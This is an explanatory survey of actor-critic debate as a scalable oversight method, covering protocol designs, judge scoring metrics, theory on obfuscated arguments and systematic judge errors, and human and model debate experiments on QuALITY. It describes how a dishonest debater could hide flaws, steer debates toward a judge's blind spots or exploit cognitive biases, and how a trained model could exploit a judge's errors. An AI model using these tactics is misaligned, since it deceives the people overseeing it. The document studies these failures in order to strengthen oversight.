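# Actor-critic debate for question answering: how a critic's objections affect the accuracy of a weaker judge

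## The answering model, the critic and the judge

Actor-critic debate is a method for checking a language model's answers. One model, the actor, answers a question. Another model, the critic, examines the answer and may argue that it is wrong. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and accepts or rejects the answer. The method descends from a 2018 proposal to use debate for AI safety. Researchers study it mainly as a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that know more or reason better than the people supervising them. These researchers want to know whether the critic's objections make the judge right more often.

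In one example, the actor answers a psychology question about a well-known experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills on people who went through a severe initiation to join a group. The actor wrongly picks option A, that these people found the group less interesting and enjoyable, and argues that discomfort makes people dislike the group. The critic argues for option B, that they found it more interesting and enjoyable, because shared hardship can create a lasting bond with a group. It adds two academic citations. A judge who remembers the experiment can reject A without the critic's help. Otherwise, the judge has to choose between two plausible explanations, with citations that may be impossible to look up. If the judge finds the critic's explanation more convincing, the judge rejects A, and if not, the judge accepts a wrong answer.

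The actor's and critic's turns in this exchange come from a transcript in *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024). That experiment had no judge, so the last step is hypothetical. The paper also includes the same critic's reply from before training, which told the actor that A was correct and added a supporting remark. Critics can therefore fail by agreeing with a wrong answer as well as by objecting badly. The trained critic reached the right option but didn't give the usual explanation, which is that people who have given up a lot for membership persuade themselves it was worth it. In most of the experiments that follow, the judge rules on the answer and not on the argument, so a poorly argued objection to a wrong answer still counts as a success.

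The critique is the critic's first statement about the answer. A rebuttal round is any later exchange in which the actor or the critic replies to the other. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares a short form, in which the judge votes after the solution and the critique, with a longer one in which the actor can answer the critique before the judge votes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both models speak at once in each round, so neither sees the other's current message. Elasky and colleagues call the actor a "proposer". Kenton and colleagues (2026) call it a "generator" or "Alice", and call the critic "Bob".

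### One name, two designs

The words "actor" and "critic" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. There the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the actor's present situation. That critic produces a number. It does not argue. A critic in a debate writes prose, and the effect of the prose depends on who reads it and how. (ACC-Collab does use something like a value estimate, but the critic has no part in computing it: the researchers restart a discussion from a given message several times and count how often the actor ends up right.)

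In the judged design, the critic addresses a judge, which gives a verdict on the actor's unchanged answer. Elasky and colleagues use this design, as do both studies led by Kenton. ACC-Collab uses the advisory design, in which the critic addresses the actor instead. The actor answers the question, the critic comments, and the actor writes a new answer after rereading the question, its previous answer and the comment. Each discussion has five rounds, and the score is the accuracy of the actor's final answer.

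The two designs also reward the models differently. In the 2026 mathematics study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes go to the actor, the actor's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, so whatever one gains the other loses. Estornell and colleagues instead train both models to reach a correct final answer. A baseless objection in the advisory design can persuade the actor to abandon a correct answer, while in the judged design the answer stays the same but the judge can wrongly reject it. So even if criticism improves a team's answers, that is little evidence that a weaker judge could tell the team's good objections from its bad ones.

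Judged designs also differ in whether the critic may agree with the actor's answer. Elasky and colleagues allow this, and both models can win or lose. In other experiments the critic must oppose whatever the actor says, so the judge can learn only from the content of the objection. When the critic may agree, its choice to agree or disagree is also evidence, roughly as reliable as the critic is at telling right answers from wrong ones.

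### What makes results hard to compare

Debate setups differ greatly in what the judge lacks. In the hidden-text setting, the debaters can read a source passage and the judge cannot. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used short stories as the hidden text. The debaters could quote from the story, a tool marked each quotation that matched the text word for word, and the judge was told to trust only marked quotations. A debater can help such a judge simply by quoting a sentence the judge has not seen.

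In the capability-gap setting, the judge is the weaker model but sees all the information, so the critic has to point out something the judge could have checked but missed, such as an input on which a program fails. The size of the gap varies widely. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles alone, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. In another pairing, on programming problems, the debater solved 65.2% and the judge solved 52.0%. In the mathematics study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the actor could before training.

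With assigned sides, the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend, even if the debater thinks it false. Whether sides are assigned matters most for consultancy, the usual comparison condition, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy twice, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so a judge who believes everything the consultant says scores exactly 50%. In open consultancy the consultant argues for the answer it chose itself, and the same judge scores whatever the consultant would have scored alone, which would be about 74% for the strongest model that Elasky and colleagues used on code. Assigned consultancy is therefore much easier to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make this point about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where they call consultancy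 probably a weak baseline.

The judge-alone baseline, the judge's accuracy when it sees no arguments, is a more demanding comparison than consultancy. A protocol that beats consultancy but not this baseline has only undone the harm the consultant did to the judge's accuracy. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, without access to the story, the model judge scored 48% and human judges scored 60%, where guessing gives 50%. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, which serves as a ceiling for how far debate could raise accuracy. The capability-gap setting has no such ceiling, because there is no missing text to give the judge.

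"Judge alone" also changes meaning when the actor writes its own answer instead of defending one of two given options. The judge can attempt the problem from scratch or grade the actor's answer with no further argument, and Elasky and colleagues measure both. In the mathematics study, the lone judge reads a full worked solution, so it has already seen the actor's argument. Given options also make the judge's job easier because one of the two is always correct, so refuting one proves the other. If the judge rejects an answer the actor wrote itself, it still doesn't know the correct one.

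| Study | What the judge lacks | Source of the disputed answer | Sides | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | Two given options | Assigned | Judge alone, consultancy |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | The article in three tasks; in the other six usually only skill | Two given options | Assigned, plus a version in which one debater defends its own choice | Judge alone, consultancy, open consultancy |
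| Elasky and colleagues | Skill | The actor's own program or puzzle solution | Free | Open consultancy, judge with the answer only |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Skill | The actor's own mathematics solution | Critic gains when the judge rejects | Judge with the solution only |

### The question sets

Most hidden-text experiments use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) because it pairs long passages with questions designed to be impossible to answer by skimming. Pang, Parrish and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and write ten four-option questions on each. The passages are mainly science fiction from Project Gutenberg, with some magazine articles and other non-fiction.

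Two groups of annotators then tested every question. Five people read the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to search the passage and 5 more seconds to answer. Another three to five read the whole passage without a time limit. If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong and the careful readers agreed on an answer, the question went into the HARD subset and its writer earned a bonus. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 remained, almost exactly half of them HARD. New annotators, deciding by majority vote, agreed with the official answer on 93.5% of a sample, and on 89.1% of its HARD questions.

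An easy example is "What is Russell's greatest fear?" The options are disappointment, losing his mind, being lost and alone (the correct answer), and living forever. Someone who hasn't read the story can only guess, but someone with the right paragraph might not need the rest. *L-Eval* (2023), a later test of long-text models that reused 202 of the questions, reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to answer most of them, which suits debaters who can quote the story.

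The other sets that recur in this literature are simpler to describe. The sizes are those that Estornell and colleagues give.

- BoolQ has about 12,000 yes-no questions, each with a short Wikipedia text. One is whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Models probably know many of the answers without the text.
- MMLU has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions at high-school and college level, across mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and much else.
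- GPQA has very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which its makers designed so that a web search would not give the answer away.
- TruthfulQA has questions that tempt a model to repeat common human misconceptions.
- SciQ has about 13,000 multiple-choice science questions.
- ARC-Challenge is the harder part of a collection of school science questions, made up of those that simple search and word-association programs got wrong.

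ARC-Challenge is easy to confuse with ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that are not multiple-choice. Estornell and colleagues cite the ARC-AGI paper for their roughly 7,000 ARC questions, apparently by mistake, since they describe the questions as multiple-choice. Elasky and colleagues did use the grid puzzles, from the newer ARC-AGI-2.

Debate experiments usually need two sides, so researchers cut four options to two. They keep the correct answer and one wrong answer, but they differ in how they choose the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues drew it at random in 2024, while Khan and colleagues kept the best distractor, meaning the most tempting wrong answer. For the question about Russell, a random draw might keep "living forever" even if a reader would find "losing his mind" more tempting. Random draws should therefore give easier questions on average. However, when Pang and colleagues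 asked their annotators to name the best distractor, agreement was low (a median of 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Either method raises the expected score from guessing from 25% to 50% and leaves the actor only one wrong answer it could choose.

Age is a problem for nearly all of these sets. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks for their 2026 study and found that most were either saturated, meaning that current models already get almost everything right, or noisily labelled. When the actor is nearly always right, the critic has very few errors to catch, and some of the apparent errors will be mistakes in the answer key. The study used programming-contest problems and grid puzzles instead.

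### Scoring the judge

When the judge chooses between two given options in random order, plain accuracy is a fair measure, because a judge that always picks the first option gets about half the questions right. It is not a fair measure when the actor writes its own answers. If 90 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 90% even though it missed all 10 wrong answers.

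The judge makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong answer, and a false rejection when it rejects a right one. Papers usually call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives". Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances worse if the verdicts are used to train a model, because they reward flawed reasoning, while a false rejection only withholds a reward that the model had earned.

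Macro-F1 gives right and wrong answers equal weight by averaging the F1 scores for each. For right answers, F1 combines precision (the share of answers the judge labelled right that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that the judge labelled right) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The judge that accepts everything has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1 on right answers, which gives an F1 of 0.947. It never identifies a wrong answer, so its F1 on wrong answers is 0 and its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

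The Matthews correlation coefficient, which the 2026 mathematics study uses, measures how closely verdicts track the truth. Write TP for right answers accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected, FP for false acceptances and FN for false rejections. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. If a judge accepts every answer, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which analysts conventionally count as 0. Kenton and colleagues chose the coefficient because it uses all four counts, is less distorted than accuracy when right answers far outnumber wrong ones, and falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. They treat a fall in the coefficient during training as the sign that a model is exploiting the judge's errors.

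Compare the accept-everything judge with a more careful one, which catches six wrong answers in ten at the price of rejecting one right answer in ten:

| Judge | Right answers in 100 | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections | Macro-F1 | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 90% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0.47 | undefined |
| Careful | 90 | 87% | 4 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
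| Careful | 50 | 75% | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The careful judge has lower accuracy than the one that checks nothing, but the other two measures correctly rank it higher. Both of these measures still depend on the actor. In the last row, the judge errs at the same rates as before, but both of its scores rise because more of the answers are wrong. Macro-F1 figures from studies whose actors differ in skill are therefore only loosely comparable, and it is safer to compare two conditions on the same set of answers.

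## What theory says an objection is worth to a judge

### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

People can often recognise a mistake they could not have found themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, based the original case for debate on this. Someone who cannot solve a problem may still be able to check a solution. If the solution is too hard to check, they may be able to check a flaw that someone else points out, and if the alleged flaw is also doubtful, a further reply can show what is wrong with it. Their central claim is that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

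The game is easy to write down. Let J(q, x, y) be the probability that the judge accepts answer x to question q after reading critique y. The critic looks for the y that makes this probability lowest, so an actor that wants to win should choose

x* = argmax over x of [ min over y of J(q, x, y) ]

which is the answer that best survives its strongest critique. This pushes the actor towards right answers under two conditions. Every wrong answer must have some critique that makes the judge reject it, and at least one right answer must survive every critique, including dishonest ones. Without the first condition, the actor can get away with a wrong answer. Without the second, a right answer is no safer than a wrong one.

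One critique may not be enough, as the paper's holiday example shows. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which favours Alaska, but the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped early could have been sure of an answer that the next message would overturn.

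In principle, longer debates let the judge rule on harder problems. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a fast procedure can check. Irving and colleagues proved that with enough rounds and perfect play, an equally fast judge can rule correctly on every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

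Counting primes is another of the paper's examples. Suppose the actor says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. It must also give a count for each half of the range, say four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The critic points to the upper half, which has only two, and the actor has to split that half in turn. After four splits, the only claim left in dispute is that 15 is prime, which the judge can see is false. A range of a million numbers takes only about 20 splits.

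The paper also reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the digit, one arguing for the right label and one for a wrong label, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the image. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels and 88.9% of the time on pixels that the programs chose, when the dishonest program had to name its false label at the start. Without that requirement, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%. This is evidence for the central claim in an unusual kind of debate, because the programs could not show the judge false evidence, as they could if they argued in sentences. The dishonest program also tended to succeed where the judge was weak, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8.

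### When an objection raises accuracy

Real judges meet the two conditions only partly, and a simple model shows how much that matters. Let p be the share of the actor's answers that are right. After reading the critique, the judge rejects a share u of the wrong answers and a share s of the right ones. Then

accuracy = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)u

The ideal game has u = 1 and s = 0. In an example with invented numbers, p = 0.7 and a judge working alone accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones. This judge is right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% of the time. Suppose a critic's objections raise the rejection rate for wrong answers to 70%. Accuracy then improves only if 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3 × 0.7 is more than 0.75, so s must stay below about 23%.

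With a better actor, the critic has less room for error. Out of 1,000 answers at p = 0.9, 100 are wrong. The judge catches 40 of them alone and another 30 with the critic's help. Of the 900 right answers, the judge alone rejects 90, and 30 more false rejections would cancel the gain. The limit on s is therefore 120 out of 900, or about 13%.

| Share of right answers (p) | Accuracy of the judge alone | The critic (u = 0.7) helps only if s is below |
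| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 65% | 40% |
| 70% | 75% | 23% |
| 90% | 85% | 13% |
| 97% | 88.5% | 11% |

A critic that helps early in training could therefore do harm later, after the actor has improved, even if the judge responds to objections exactly as before. The limit is looser if false acceptances are worse than false rejections. If each false acceptance counts as three errors, the limit at p = 0.9 rises from 13% to 20%. In the pairings where Elasky and colleagues found a benefit, there were fewer false acceptances and the rate of false rejections stayed roughly the same, which is close to the most favourable case.

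If a critic must object to every answer, the fact that it objects gives the judge no information, because right and wrong answers draw objections equally often. An answer with a 30% chance of being wrong before the objection has the same chance after it. A judge who becomes more suspicious anyway will do worse. Suppose 70% of answers are right, and the objections raise the share of wrong answers the judge rejects from 40% to 70% and the share of right answers it rejects from 10% to 40%. The judge's accuracy then drops from 75% to 63%.

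Suppose instead that the critic is free to agree, and that it objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. At p = 0.7, an objection raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 30% to about 63%, and agreement lowers it to about 10%. A judge who copied this critic's verdicts would be right 80% of the time. But copying helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it leaves the judge unprotected against a critic that lies.

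If the critic always objects, the judge has to rely on the objection's content. A counterexample that the judge can test is strong evidence against the answer. A weak objection from a capable critic is some evidence for the answer, since the critic would presumably have used a better objection if it had one. In both cases the judge must be able to tell a good objection from a bad one. In the original proposal, neither debater had to object, because both could choose what to argue for and could even argue for the same answer.

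### Flaws that nobody can locate

The prime-counting debate works only if the critic can identify which half contains the false count. A dishonest actor can choose an argument whose false step the critic can't locate. Take a number that is the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The actor claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both models can use the test to show that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can identify which. If the critic has to choose one range to dispute, it will probably choose one that has no factor, and the actor will win the point.

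This is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in debate experiments. It is the main theoretical objection to debate, and no simple rule lets the judge solve it. If the judge sides with the actor whenever the critic fails to name the faulty step, long wrong arguments succeed and u falls. If the judge instead sides with the critic for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, long correct arguments fail too and s rises.

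One solution is to stop dividing arguments into parts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related weakness in the 2018 theory, where the honest debater might need an exponential number of computing steps, far too many for any real machine. In the paper's protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, which grows much more slowly with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large change to a computer program, this would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

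*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate that still divides the argument into parts but doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. The actor, here called the prover, divides its argument into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The actor then picks a subclaim and says whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right. The actor divides that subclaim in turn, and the debate continues this way until it reaches a subclaim simple enough for a human to judge. The actor earns a reward proportional to the critic's error, but only if it named the direction of the error correctly, and the critic loses whatever the actor gains.

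In the factoring example, suppose exactly one of the ten statements is false. The critic can give each statement a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that they are not all true, so it can reject the actor's conclusion without saying which one is false. The actor could respond that 90% is too low for a particular statement. If a human then finds that statement true, the actor gains 0.1, and if it is false, the actor loses 0.9. An actor that has no information about which statement is false will win nine times out of ten and gain nothing on average.

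An honest actor can win this game if it can answer every subclaim it introduces and its conclusion is not too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims. The paper calls an argument ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most of the studies find this has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A deduction with 50 steps that must all hold is much more fragile. Its ρ is 50, because a 2% chance of error in each step could be enough to make the conclusion false.

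An actor defending a right answer loses if the only arguments for it are unstable. The protection against dishonest actors doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol keeps false acceptances down by allowing more false rejections. By the accuracy formula, this is a poor tradeoff if nearly all answers are right and the two errors are equally harmful, but it may be a good one if accepting a wrong answer is dangerous.

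The guarantees also weaken as arguments grow. An honest actor is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument divides. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256, on a scale that gives similarly small weights to the initial claim and the first round of debate, and the largest weight to the final human judgement. The amount of computation the critic needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each division. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the theory requires arguments that divide into a few parts at a time. It also requires training to bring both models close to an equilibrium, in which neither can gain much by changing its strategy. A July 2026 revision corrected the original main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly.

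### How many checks the judge has to make

The judge's time also matters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured it as the smallest number of bits of the question and the transcript that a judge must read to reach the right verdict, which they call the debate query complexity. In their basic method, the actor writes down every intermediate result of a computation, and the critic either accepts them all or points to one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads where the critic is pointing, then the disputed result and the two values that went into it. For a computation with m elementary steps, this takes at most log₂ m + 3 bits. With a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to find the disputed result and three to check it.

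The general theorem is that any problem debate can decide efficiently needs only a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The paper puts this at about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. But 20 is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit of the input. If checking the debate takes n² steps for an input of n bits, the paper's formula gives 43 queries. Randomly choosing which places to read would lower the minimum by at most about three.

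Either number is tiny compared with the length of the whole transcript. However, each query reads a single bit, whereas a human judge would probably have to read and understand a sentence or a paragraph. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the faulty step and obfuscated arguments cannot arise. The verdict depends on one disputed step, so a judge who is wrong about that step will reach the wrong verdict.

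### Judges who make predictable mistakes

Most of this theory takes human judgement as given. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the human is a function that returns yes or no to any question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) disputes the usual assumption that one person can judge each subclaim correctly. Some subclaims will be hard judgement calls, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another is secretly working against its overseers. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) account for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. That work concerns a single model with no opponent, but both error rates would also matter in a debate.

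It also matters whether the judge's errors are random. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models human judgement as a probability distribution over the answers to each question. Asking a question several times removes the noise if people usually get it right, but confirms the mistake if they usually get it wrong. A dishonest actor can exploit the questions people usually get wrong, because it chooses how to divide its argument and so influences which question finally reaches the judge. A judge who is right about 99% of questions could still decide most debates wrongly if the actor knows how to steer them to the other 1%.

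*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), showed that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and proposed diverse juries to reduce the risk. Some evidence suggests that human judges are open to this kind of attack. In 121 of 196 cases in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with the debater who exploited a cognitive bias. Noticing the bias didn't seem to help, since eight of the 13 judges who alluded to it when explaining their decisions still chose that debater.

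A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 75% of the time reach the right majority verdict 84% of the time, and seven do so 93% of the time. But on a question where each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority verdict is right 35% of the time with three judges and 29% with seven. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on the questions that a dishonest actor would aim for. A jury would leave the actor fewer such questions only if its members had different weak points.

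Language models seem to share many weaknesses. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries from its five best model judges, and the best jury scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Carro and colleagues tested the jury proposal more directly, using panels of model judges prompted to start with a true or false belief about the topic. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any voting or discussion rule. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-member panels that mixed models and personas. In panels built from one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48% with discussion, but that drop could be due to chance. These results fit the prediction that diversity matters more than numbers, though either the mix of models or the mix of personas could explain the gain. The debaters defended fixed statements and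 could not search for the jurors' shared mistakes, which a dishonest actor in the theory would do.

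## Reading-comprehension experiments in which the judge cannot see the text

In 2022, researchers at New York University began running experiments on how well real judges tell a good objection from a bad one, using the stories in QuALITY. In these studies and their successors, the judge chose between one right and one wrong answer, and each answer had its own defender. Nobody picked an answer freely, so there was no actor in the strict sense. The defender of the wrong answer stands in for an actor that has made a mistake, and the opponent for the critic.

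### Two null results

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for answers assigned to them. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three extracts from the story. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge picked a right answer they had defended and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

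The judges were 194 crowdworkers with 90 seconds per question. They could look at the story, but it was about 5,000 words long, so they only had time to search it. They had either the story alone, the story with the writers' extracts, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments. Judges did best with extracts and no arguments, and worst with the story alone. About half the questions had a wrong option that both hurried and careful readers had found tempting. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts added, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments.

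Time pressure does not seem to explain the result, since pilot judges who had 120 seconds did hardly better than those who had 60. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the extracts were more accurate than those who didn't, but there was no such difference for reading the arguments. Nearly a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

Another possible explanation was that each writer had defended an answer without seeing the opposing argument, so nobody had pointed out the mistakes in either one. A second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Ten professional writers each attacked existing arguments and supplied new extracts. The judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32, and they had up to five minutes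 per verdict with the story available. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, and they could abstain.

| What the judge had besides the story | First verdict (right / wrong / abstained) | Second verdict, after counter-arguments or their extracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extracts only | 74.8% / 17.1% / 8.0% | 74.8% / 17.5% / 7.7% |
| Extracts and arguments | 72.8% / 20.4% / 6.8% | 72.2% / 20.7% / 7.1% |

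The scoring behind these figures made it worth answering when a judge was at least 60% sure. When the researchers raised that threshold to 75%, judges gave wrong answers about 13% of the time with or without arguments. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation for these results, since annotators rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

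One of the questions asks what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer on the wrong side suggested that these masters were probably bounty hunters. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it included a passage in which the masters want to question and examine the passengers. The lack of any mention of bounty hunters is decisive, but no extract can prove it. A judge in the extracts-only condition would also have seen the quoted passage.

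The baseline judge in the two-turn study and the best-performing judge in the single-turn study already had the passages that the writers considered most useful. In both studies, Parrish and colleagues measured how much the arguments added to this evidence and found no benefit. The later studies with positive results used baselines that gave the judge much less evidence.

### Human debaters and a judge with no story

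In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story but could talk to the debaters. Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, took turns debating and judging. Both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns, and the judge commented or asked questions in each round. A statement could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of certified quotation from the story. The consultant in the comparison condition had twice the character limit, so judges read about the same amount per round in both conditions.

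Judges reported a probability for each answer and decided when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This gave them a reason to report what they believed and to stop once they were unlikely to learn much from another round.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters, out of 500) |
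| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

Human debate's ten-point advantage over human consultancy is narrowly significant (p = 0.04). The team introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after debates began, so the two conditions also differed in who took part and how much practice they had. Michael and colleagues ran partial checks for these differences. The experiment had no judge-alone condition, but in 91% of debates the judge gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before seeing any arguments, so judges began with almost no basis for choosing an answer.

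Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. GPT-4 quoted little, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. Judges were also more accurate when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human consultants who defended a wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. So debate beat consultancy only where the consultants were good at misleading judges.

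A judge who declared 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Human debate was the only condition with a better average score, at −0.89. The other conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, partly because judges lost points for extra rounds that taught them little, and partly because they were overconfident when they felt nearly sure.

The researchers also reviewed the mistaken verdicts, about 25 in each human condition, and assigned each one every cause that applied. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence 46% of the time, and the judge missed a clear argument 38% of the time. In a quarter of these debates, the judge stopped after one round, before the honest debater could answer a lie.

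### Model debaters and stronger results

Khan and colleagues' study is the best-known positive result for debate. The team used GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model than the GPT-4 version in the 2023 experiment, and selected the model's arguments for persuasiveness. From QuALITY's HARD questions, they kept only those that every annotator working without a time limit had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Most of the stories dated from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the human judges were unlikely to have read them.

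Each debate had three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time and could see only the earlier rounds, so they could not answer each other until round two. The instructions asked for about 100 words per argument, and the software rejected arguments under 70 or over 150 words. Consultants could use 300 words, so every transcript was capped at 900. These limits were necessary because model judges favoured longer arguments regardless of quality. Model judges also favoured answers in certain positions, so they judged each debate twice, with the order swapped.

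The software verified each quotation by looking for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. This detects invented text, but not real sentences quoted out of context. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% on their own. The model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 48% on its own and 92.5% when given the story. Debate raised its accuracy to 76%, closing about 60% of that gap, and consultancy raised it to 54%. The human judges were not tested with the story, but they would probably have scored above the 89% that annotators reached on QuALITY's HARD questions, because the team had filtered its questions more carefully.

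The main human test had 21 judges and 953 verdicts, but only 47 questions. The 60% baseline came from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain for humans also includes any difference in difficulty between the batches. The difference between debate and consultancy doesn't have this problem, and it was significant both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to human accuracy in debates, and it made model judges slightly less accurate.

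Human judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Combining the verdicts of six judges, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as much as 98%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts raised accuracy by four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

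The paper's title refers to its most surprising finding, that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive mainly by best-of-N sampling. The debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and a second model, which like the judge could not see the story, rated how convincing each version was beside a dummy reply that claimed only that the other answer was best. The highest-rated version went into the debate. The second model was not given the correct answer, so the selection did not directly favour truth.

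To measure persuasiveness, the team ran a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models and gave each an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

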